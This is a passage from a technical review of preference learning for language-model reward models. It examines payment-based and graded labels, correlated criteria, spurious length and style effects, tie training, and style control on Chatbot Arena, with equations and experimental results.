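Two of the paper's checks on the data are weaker than they look. Whitfill and Slocum found that the payments did not follow a logistic distribution and took this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in judging a given pair, and the gap in value between the two answers can have any distribution across pairs. They also found that training on payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than training on preferences. This is good evidence that the payments contain more than noise, but weaker evidence that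 they measure value, because only the method trained on payments had trained on the quantity it had to predict.

### Three experiments with payments

The first experiment tested the theorem's central claim on a small scale. Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differed on three prompts and had labelers choose the better answer to each prompt, state a payment, and say which model they preferred overall. Training then adjusted a single number, which set the weight of each model in a mixture of the two. A method succeeded if it put more weight on the model the labeler preferred, and either choice counted as a success if the labeler was indifferent. Across 401 cases, training on payments succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

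The methods disagreed in only 48 of the 401 cases, so knowing the strength of a preference usually made no difference. In those 48 cases, payments succeeded 92% of the time and DPO 33%. This fits the theorem well, since comparisons were usually sufficient but were unreliable when the prompts conflicted. The difference may be inflated, because the researchers had piloted several versions of the task and expanded the one with promising results.

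In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the human labelers, and its scores were treated as the true rewards. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the exact difference between two answers' scores, and another trained only on the sign of that difference. The first copy reached a mean true reward 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the second after more than 14,000. The two copies performed about equally on pairs with small score differences, and the first copy's advantage grew with the size of the difference.

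Since nobody had to estimate a value, this shows roughly what perfect information about strength could add. But the conditions were unusually harsh for ordinal training, because the signs contained no errors and so lacked even the clues that labelers give when they waver. Some of the gain may also come from the squared error, since the loss function changed along with the labels.

The third experiment repeated the training with the human payments. The table shows how often each trained model ranked the preferred answer higher on held-out pairs, followed by its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

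| Measure | Trained on preferences | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments barely changed the unweighted result, as the theory would predict if training shifts effort from small improvements to large ones. The loss on style and gain on substance also fit this explanation. But the gains are small, and both models were close to guessing on most of these measures. The payment-weighted measure also favors the method that trained on payments, so Claude's importance ratings are the fairer test.

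The results also depended heavily on $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, payments led 65.0% to 50.0% on the unweighted measure, and with a weight of 0.25 both methods fell to 34.0%, well below chance. Payments led on both weighted measures at all three values of $\beta$, which supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

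### Graded preference labels

A less drastic remedy is to let labelers choose grades such as "slightly better" or "tied". Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3 but, like Bai and colleagues, discarded much of the information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta merged the top two levels and dropped all pairs in the other two.

Liu and colleagues propose turning each grade into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 and training on

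$$-Z\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. A clear win for the first answer has $Z=1$ and a tie has $Z=0.5$. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer, which makes $Z=0.75$. Their theory needs one assumption, that for any pair the grades average out to the true share of people who prefer the first answer.

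Under that assumption, grades reduce noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also call a tie, scored as 0.5, the same average could come from 60% choosing the first answer and 40% calling a tie, which would lower the variance to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that less noisy grades like these reduce a reward model's capacity to fit chance patterns in a limited dataset.

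The expected loss is also provably the same for graded and binary labels, so with unlimited data both would produce the same reward model. Grades defined in this way reduce the amount of data needed, but they don't show how much better an answer is. Correcting a dose and correcting a spelling both still get a grade close to 1, because nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer in each case.

The gain in speed can be useful. Liu and colleagues simulated labels with a strong reward model and trained two small ones on them. Using five levels instead of two raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. Most of the gain came from adding ties. The simulation guaranteed that its grades satisfied the assumption, but human annotators' grades may not. The meaning of "slightly better" isn't settled either, since the experiment set it at 80% and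 a plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* mentions 60%.

Grades can show how much better an answer is if they describe the size of the gap instead of the share of people who agree. Developers have tried this with rules of thumb, as when Llama 2's developers required a larger score difference for pairs with stronger grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces such hand-picked numbers with thresholds that the model learns. A score difference above the highest threshold predicts the strongest grade, a difference between the thresholds closest to zero on either side predicts a tie, and the other grades fall in between.

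On RewardBench, a model trained this way made 282 errors, against 433 for plain Bradley–Terry training on the same pairs. The average score gap on its errors was also much smaller, 0.5 against 3.8, though this may partly reflect a narrower range of scores overall. The advantage over the older rules of thumb is less clear, as the best version of the method had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The top grade also has no upper limit, so an answer could be labelled "significantly better" whether the other one recommends a dangerous dose or is merely useless.

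### How reliable stated strength is

All of these remedies require people to judge strength consistently. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), about nine people rated each of 200 answers on a scale from 1 to 100. For written answers, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.24, where 1 would mean that ratings depended only on the answer. Averaging all the raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.74. Some of this noise comes from people who rate everything high or low, and that part would cancel out when the same person compares two answers, as in the payment task. Even so, the payment labelers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small shared set of pairs.

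The ratings tracked people's choices. When Broukhim and colleagues asked raters for an overall preference between written answers, those who picked a winner had scored the answers 42 points apart on average, and those who called a tie had scored them 3 points apart. In half of the comparisons with a declared winner, the gap was below 34 points, so the preferences recorded as wins varied widely in strength.

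Kaufmann and colleagues compared several signs of preference strength on a dataset with four annotations per pair. Their method ranks pairs by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score differences. Using choice frequency, measured as agreement among the four annotators, raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry training. Using annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using the time they took to answer did not help. Choice frequency thus worked better than stated strength, despite its flaws, but it requires several labels per pair, and stated strength was measured crudely, with only two levels.

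Ranking pairs by strength of preference also suggests a way around the theorem without using money or a numerical scale. The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but a labeler could also compare two improvements, for example by judging whether correcting the dose matters more than correcting the spelling. The hospital and the publisher would answer that question differently. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings of differences determine a person's values up to a linear transformation.

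## How one label mixes several criteria

Even a label that recorded exactly how much better one answer is would not show what made it better. The simplest model of an overall verdict treats quality as a weighted sum. If $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are an answer's scores on accuracy, completeness, length and so on, and $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the weights that the labeler gives them, the answer's value is

$$r = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_k z_k .$$

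Write $\delta_i$ for answer B's score on criterion $i$ minus answer A's. The labeler picks B when

$$w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_k\delta_k + \varepsilon > 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the random part of the judgment. If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. The label records only the sign of the noisy total.

Suppose that answer B on boiling water scores one point lower than A on accuracy, two points higher on length, and the same on everything else. A labeler who weights accuracy at 1 and length at 0.6 scores B 0.2 points above A and leans slightly toward B. A labeler who ignores accuracy and weights length at 3 scores B 6 points above A and picks B almost every time. If both pick B, their labels are identical.

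The weighted sum is a simplification, because the value of a quality such as brevity depends on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the best length for a summary is not the best length for creative writing. The problems below arise even when the weights stay fixed.

### Separating the criteria with many labels

One label cannot identify the weights, but a large dataset can if the criteria vary independently from pair to pair. Some pairs will contain equally accurate answers of different lengths, and how often the longer answer wins shows the weight on length. If it wins 62% of the time when it scores one point higher on length, the weight is about 0.5, because $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. Other pairs show the weight on accuracy in the same way. Logistic regression, the method behind the Bradley–Terry loss, estimates all the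 weights at once, even without pairs that match exactly on every other criterion.

The criteria don't have to be independent. In principle the weights are recoverable as long as no criterion is an exact combination of the others, but correlated criteria require more labels. For two criteria whose differences have correlation $\rho$, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 1.6 times as many labels at a correlation of 0.6, 5 times as many at 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99. If the difference in accuracy score between two answers always equaled the difference in length score, no amount of data would separate the two weights. The labels would determine only their sum, so a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on length would fit exactly as well as the reverse.

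This calculation also assumes that someone has scored every answer on every criterion. A reward model gets only the text and has to learn which features matter.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which we can infer from preference labels what people would choose among answers they have never seen. They use the framework of causal inference, treating each pair of answers as a treatment and the label as its outcome. First, the recorded label must be the verdict the labeler would give on that pair. Second, which prompts and answers a labeler sees must be independent of what that labeler prefers. Third, every possible pair must have had some chance of appearing in the data.

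Text datasets can't meet that last requirement, because no dataset can cover more than a small fraction of the possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker conditions. A limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, must capture everything that affects people's preferences, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. The second condition is hard to meet for answers that are both complete and short, since complete answers are usually long. The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and none of them concerns whether the label is holistic.

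### Truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback

To measure the effect of correlated criteria, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers have separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed each preference label from these scores instead of asking people to choose, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and broke ties at random. The reward model, a small network on top of a fixed Llama-3-8B model, was trained on the labels but not the scores.

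They sampled selectively to build four training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between the two differences ranged from 0 to 0.9. They tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on conflicting pairs, where one answer was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs in training (approximate) | Accuracy on familiar kinds of pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
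|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column gives the share of pairs in which the two criteria favor different answers, using the paper's formula for normally distributed scores, $\frac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. This share explains the decline, because only conflicting pairs show how the criteria trade off. When one answer is better on both criteria, any positive weights give the right winner. At a correlation of 0.9, about 2,150 of the 15,000 training pairs conflict, compared with 7,500 at zero.

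Accuracy on familiar pairs barely changed, so a developer who ran the usual test on held-out data would have missed the problem. The labels followed the formula, so human bias did not contribute. Conflicting pairs were harder even at zero correlation, so the fall from 64.5% to 57.8% is a fairer measure of the lost accuracy than the ten-point gap in the bottom row. In UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two criteria is 0.63, close to the value in the third row, where the loss is about five points.

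Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this loss as statistical. The weights are still identifiable, and unlimited data would recover them.

### When labelers' aims shape their prompts

Labelers and prompts can also be correlated. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask more specialized questions than other users and also like more technical answers. If everyone judges the answers to their own prompts, the data cannot show whether a technical answer suits the question or the person who asked it.

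Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on Bai and colleagues' data. Workers who judged helpfulness had mostly asked for assistance, while those who judged harmlessness had tried to provoke harmful replies. Synthetic labels from earlier research supplied the missing combinations, such as which reply to a provocative prompt was more helpful. The researchers then varied the share of 30,000 training examples in which the type of prompt matched the labeling criterion, and gave the reward model the criterion for each label.

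When half of the training examples were matched, a standard reward model was 60.0% accurate on mismatched test examples and 60.9% accurate on matched ones. When all of the training examples were matched, its accuracy fell to 54.9% on mismatched test examples and rose to 64.1% on matched ones. In the fully matched training data, nobody concerned with helpfulness had judged the replies to a provocative prompt.

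A redesigned model helped as long as training included some mismatches. It had a separate output for each aim and was penalized for encoding clues about which aim went with a text. When 80% of the training examples matched, the redesign raised accuracy on mismatched examples from 56.7% to 61.3%. When all of them matched, the redesigned model scored 53.5%, no better than the standard one. This test is optimistic, since developers rarely know each labeler's aim. The confounding also occurred even though each label served a single aim, which made the labels closer to per-criterion labels than to holistic ones.

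### Mean bias and correlation leakage

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's UltraFeedback experiment, more data would eventually solve the problem. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, make the stronger claim that preference training gives weight to spurious features even with unlimited data. A spurious feature, such as length, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes an answer good.

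They analyze DPO for a policy that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. Let $\Delta\phi$ list the feature differences between the chosen and the rejected answer, and let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since the start of training. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$. Its average slope with respect to the weights is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi\big].$$

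While the two answers' scores stay close together, $1-\sigma(z)$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{z}{4}$. Substituting this and setting the slope to zero gives

$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, and $\Sigma$ describes how large the differences are and how they vary together. With $\beta=1$ and starting weights of zero, the same equation covers an ordinary reward model with a linear score. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of $\Delta\phi$ but leaves $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ unchanged. So $\Sigma$ depends only on which pairs the developers collected, and the labels affect the equation only through $\mu$.

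Now take just two features, quality and length. Scale both so that their differences have a variance of 1 when the two answers are in random order, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the differences. Solving the equation gives

$$\theta_{\text{quality}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{quality}}-\rho\,\mu_{\text{length}}}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{length}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{length}}-\rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

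The formula for length contains the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The term $\mu_{\text{length}}$ is mean bias, which raises the weight on length when chosen answers are longer on average, even if length has no correlation with quality. The term $-\rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}}$ is correlation leakage, which can give length a nonzero weight even when chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average.

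The table works through three cases with $\beta=1$ and a correlation of 0.6.

| Average quality difference | Average length difference | Fitted weight on quality | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.56 | −0.94 |

In the top row, length gets no weight even though chosen answers are longer than rejected ones: $2\times(0.3-0.6\times0.5)/0.64=0$. An average quality advantage of 0.5 normally comes with a length advantage of 0.3, which accounts for the whole difference in length. In the middle row, the length advantage is 0.1 larger than the quality advantage would normally bring, so length gains weight and quality loses some.

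The bottom row shows that "leakage" is a slightly misleading name, because it lowers the weight on length when the correlation is positive. If better answers tend to be longer but chosen answers are not longer than rejected ones, length must have counted against an answer, so the fitted weight is negative.

### Whether unlimited data removes the spurious weight

The theorem states that the weight on spurious features is "generically" nonzero whenever there is mean bias or correlation. Generically means in all cases except a set so small that randomly chosen numbers would have no chance of falling in it. Moya and colleagues recognize in their proof that the two channels can cancel exactly, and they place such cancellation in that set. But $\mu$ comes from labelers rather than a random choice, and labelers who respond only to quality produce exact cancellation.

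To see this, suppose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of $w$ on quality and none on length. Put the two answers in random order and let $\delta$ be the difference between them. The labeler's choice reverses the sign of $\delta$ when the other answer wins, so on average it multiplies $\delta$ by $2\sigma(w\,\delta_{\text{quality}})-1$. For small gaps this is about $w\,\delta_{\text{quality}}/2$, and averaging over all pairs gives

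$$\mu_{\text{quality}}\approx\frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{quality}}^2]=\frac{w}{2}, \qquad \mu_{\text{length}}\approx\frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{quality}}\,\delta_{\text{length}}]=\frac{\rho w}{2}.$$

The average length difference is therefore $\rho$ times the average quality difference, even though the weight on length is zero. With $w=1$ and $\rho=0.6$, the average difference is 0.5 for quality and 0.3 for length, as in the top row of the table.

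The small-gap approximation is rough for gaps of this size, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If the features are not perfectly correlated, Bradley–Terry training on unlimited labels from a Bradley–Terry labeler recovers that labeler's weights exactly, including the weight of zero on length in this case.

This matters for the theorem because Moya and colleagues assume that people's preferences do not respond to spurious features. Combined with Bradley–Terry labels, that assumption leads to the exception. They note that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry labelers, but using other labelers does not always avoid the exception. If the features are normally distributed, the two terms in their equation cancel for any labeler who responds only to quality.

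One of the paper's simulations fits this reading. The labels depended only on the true features, which were correlated with the spurious ones. The weights on the spurious features overshot early in training and then drifted down. After 15,000 steps they were still above the value the equation predicts, which the paper attributes to wide score gaps. Still, the downward drift is what one would expect if unlimited data and training would remove the spurious weights.

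Another simulation is harder to reconcile with cancellation. The labels again depended only on the true features, but when the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy stayed near chance even with 50,000 training pairs. This simulation capped the overall size of the weights, which encourages training to spread weight across correlated features. The cap may not explain the whole effect.

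The first training step moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$, so with averages of 0.5 for quality and 0.3 for length, length starts out with three fifths as much weight as quality. Only later training removes this overshoot, and developers often stop after a single pass through the data, so some of it may remain.

The claim about unlimited data does hold if labelers themselves reward length. The small-gap formula gives averages of 0.5 and 0.4 for labelers with weights of 0.81 on quality and 0.31 on length, and collecting more of their labels would only confirm those weights. Human labelers do often prefer longer and more confident answers. But if labelers reward length, the paper's assumption about preferences is false, and the model has fitted the labels correctly.

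It also holds if quality and length always vary together in the pairs. In the paper's test of ordinary reward modeling, the spurious feature always changed with one of the true features, so more pairs of the same kind could not have separated their effects.

Probably the most common case is a reward model that cannot detect the true criterion from the text. If it cannot check facts, and longer answers tend to be more accurate, length still helps predict accuracy no matter how many labels there are. The paper's neural-network experiment was an extreme version of this. Labels depended on a hidden quality, which the supposedly true features measured noisily and one spurious feature measured almost exactly. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy was about 25% and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

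### Training on ties

Relying on a spurious feature does little harm while the feature correlates with quality. To test what happens when it no longer does, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The model's accuracy was 92% on similar test pairs, 74% when those details had no relation to quality, and 64% when the relation was reversed.

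The proposed remedy is tie training. A tie is a pair of equally good answers, and the useful ties are those whose answers differ in spurious features, such as length. Developers pick the winner of each tie at random and add the ties to the training data without changing the DPO loss. A model that favors longer answers will be confidently wrong on about half of the ties that differ in length. Since the loss penalizes a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success, training pushes the model toward favoring neither answer in a tie.

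Because the winners of ties are random, the differences in those pairs average out to zero, so ties add nothing to $\mu$, but they increase the entry for length in $\Sigma$. If ties make up 30% of the training pairs and their squared length differences average five times those of the ordinary pairs, the weights in the middle row of the table change from 0.81 on quality and 0.31 on length to 0.96 on quality and 0.07 on length.

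In the hotel experiment, the researchers added enough ties to make up 30% of the training data. In each tie, one hotel had the best possible spurious details and the other had the worst. Accuracy stayed at 92% on familiar pairs, but rose from 74% to 83% on pairs with unrelated details and from 64% to 87% on pairs with reversed ones. The extra data alone does not explain these gains, because adding the same number of less informative ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs only to 77%. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on reversed pairs rose 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data, and only another 11 when their share increased to 50%.

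Useful ties, in which two answers are equal in quality with length set aside, are hard to find. If a labeler likes length, an overall verdict that two answers are equally good doesn't identify such a tie, because the extra length of one answer makes up for its lower quality. Weights of 0.81 and 0.31 already fit those verdicts perfectly. Identifying a useful tie requires either a separate judgment on each criterion or an edit that changes only the style. Moya and colleagues found that near-ties also work, but they leave open how to produce ties on a large scale.

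### Choosing ties and finding them in existing data

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then use it to score candidate ties and keep those with the largest score gaps. A large gap between equally good answers is a sign that the model relies heavily on something irrelevant. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed differences within the ties, they prove that, to a first approximation, no other rule based only on score gaps has a larger expected effect.

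The researchers made the candidates by editing. In the hotel task, they replaced the better hotel's seven irrelevant details with those of another hotel. In a second task, the safer of two replies was always the right choice, but the researchers had inserted emojis so that safer replies usually contained more. Deleting the emojis from a safe reply produced a version that tied with the original.

The researchers reversed the correlations at test time. With 500 ties chosen by score gap, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the whole pool. A rule that needs more computation, because it also estimates the direction in which each tie would move the model, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. In both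 tasks, the researchers knew which details were irrelevant and could change them alone, which would be much harder to do with a confident tone.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found tie-like pairs already in their data. To help a model recall facts from documents it had trained on, they used reference answers as the chosen ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones, without human labels. On questions about a collection of long stories, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO penalizes those answers along with the wrong ones.

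The researchers had a language model judge whether each rejected answer was correct. If the answer was correct, they reversed the preference and adjusted the pair's weight so that the average style difference over the whole dataset was zero. If there are two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, each reversed pair gets a weight of $\frac{2}{3}$, so the style differences sum to $2-3\times\frac{2}{3}=0$.

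It does not remove the leakage, because in the pairs with a real factual difference, the better facts still come with the reference style. Moya and colleagues' equation therefore implies that full training would give that style a negative weight. Yamamoto and Kawahara prove only that style cancels at the start of training, and they limit how far training moves the model from there.

The style-debiased version of DPO adds a per-criterion label to each pair, the judge's verdict on the facts. With it, accuracy on the story questions rose from 56.2% to 59.2% at the best point in training. Ordinary DPO never got above 56.5%, and a method that corrects only for length reached 57.3%. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the best results of three runs averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The gap was larger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, where 85% of the pairs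 differed only in style. The model scored 0.885 before preference training, 0.738 after ordinary DPO and 0.982 after the style-debiased version, though these figures come from a single run.

### How much of the confounding comes from the format

When the criteria vary independently across pairs, overall labels are enough to recover the weight labelers give each one. The criteria are therefore hard to separate mainly because of how the pairs are chosen. Developers can change the pairs and keep the same label format. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating two answers that differ in one feature. They also suggest asking labelers for short explanations, which would change the format.

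However, even well-chosen pairs don't keep unwanted criteria out of the reward model. If labelers give length a weight of 0.31, independent pairs will reveal that weight accurately, and the reward model will reproduce it. Developers can then subtract the effect of length, because a program can count words, but they can't do the same for "sounds authoritative" unless someone has identified and measured it. A label on accuracy alone excludes tone, provided that labelers can ignore tone when judging accuracy. The holistic format causes this part of the problem because it gives developers no way to tell the weights they want from the ones they don't.

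Labeling each criterion separately does not fix the problem of badly chosen pairs. If accurate answers are nearly always long, a model trained on accuracy labels can still learn to predict the labels from length. The separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness failed in much the same way when each set was collected on a different kind of prompt.

Comparing answers in pairs adds little to the confounding. An overall score for a single answer is the same weighted sum, so fitting a model to many such scores is affected by the same correlations. Comparison also cancels out anything the prompt adds equally to the value of both answers. With single scores, short answers could look good merely because they tend to follow easy questions. However, separating two correlated criteria requires more comparisons than it would precise scores.

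## Length, confident wording and unnoticed errors in human labels

The labelers' weights in the earlier examples were invented, but researchers have estimated similar weights for real labelers. They have the most data on length and formatting. They know less about confident wording and factual errors, partly because labelers often miss the errors.

### Length and formatting on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena while Claude models ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, normally ranked models by fitting one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the votes. For this analysis it added four style features, which were an answer's length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases:

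$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of one style feature. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers' values for that feature, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled so that the weights are comparable. Because of the division, 20 extra tokens have a much larger effect when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long (a ratio of 0.33) than when they are 500 and 520 tokens long (0.02).

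| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation lets a model win about 56% of its battles against an equally strong opponent, since $\sigma(0.249) \approx 0.56$. The same advantage in lists adds less than one percentage point to the win rate. These effects are small in any one battle, but a model that always writes long answers benefits in every battle. When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

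The regression separates length from a model's general strength by giving each model its own score. The weight on length therefore comes from battles in which the gap in length is unusual for those two models. But the regression can't separate length from anything else that changes with it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which a model explains its steps, which makes the answer both longer and better. Each vote for such an answer raises the weight on length.

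In the table, the weight on lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was added to the regression. Nearly three quarters of the apparent preference for lists therefore arose because answers with more lists are usually longer. Adding a measure of each answer's completeness might have reduced the weight on length in the same way, but LMSYS had no such measure.

Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as an extension of the Bradley–Terry ranking, and there is a worked example in *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code the company released publicly under its earlier name, LMArena. In 2025 Arena added emojis and tone to the features, using a language model to classify each answer's tone from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to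 make fun of them.

The new features lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta described as customized to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects in the search arena than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the company returned the search leaderboard to plain Bradley–Terry while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat, and found that voters favored the answer on the left and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena could correct for both biases by adding a term to the regression, because it knows where each answer appeared and who made each model.

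### Features that nobody chose in advance

Style control works only for features that someone thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding features in the data. The method converts both answers in a pair into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using, on average, four of 32 learned features.

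Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is prominent and describes the feature, and another model tests that description on 300 other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

The features partly match the reasons people give for their choices. In one dataset, annotators explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation for 60% of the pairs, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

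The table gives some results from five of the seven datasets. PRISM encouraged its participants to discuss contentious topics with models, and Community Alignment's annotators chose among answers that a model had written to reflect diverse values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
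| Bai and colleagues' data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

The preference for confident answers varies between datasets. Definitive answers won more often on Reddit but lost more often in PRISM, where people seem to have wanted the model to engage with contested topics without taking a side. Preferences also vary among people labeling the same data. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

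The 19-point advantage for formatting seems inconsistent with the very small weights that LMSYS found. One likely reason is that Movva and colleagues' regression doesn't control for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models use more headings and lists, the 19 points may include some of the effect of their strength and overstate the effect of formatting itself. LMSYS also divided the effect of formatting among three separate counts, so each weight reflects only part of it.

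Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because text embeddings probably do not capture whether an answer is correct. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much people reward accuracy.

Once a feature has a description, developers can decide whether to train on it. Arena voters often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal, so the researchers swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Random guessing would score 25% on those questions. Each pair in the edited data still had a single overall preference label, which suggests that developers can remove some unwanted preferences from existing labels if they can identify them.

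### How a slight preference for length affects training

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied how length affects reward models and the policies trained on them. Only one of its three main datasets, WebGPT, had labels from human annotators. WebGPT contains long answers to open-ended questions, and its annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Yet when a reward model trained on their labels scored eight answers to the same prompt, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning against that reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens.

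The 55.7% and the 0.72 are compatible because a correlation measures how closely scores follow length, which can be high even if length has little effect on people's choices. A reward model that had learned only to score longer answers slightly higher could produce scores that correlate almost perfectly with length but predict only 55.7% of the labels. The actual reward model predicted 61.5%, so it had apparently learned little beyond favoring longer answers.

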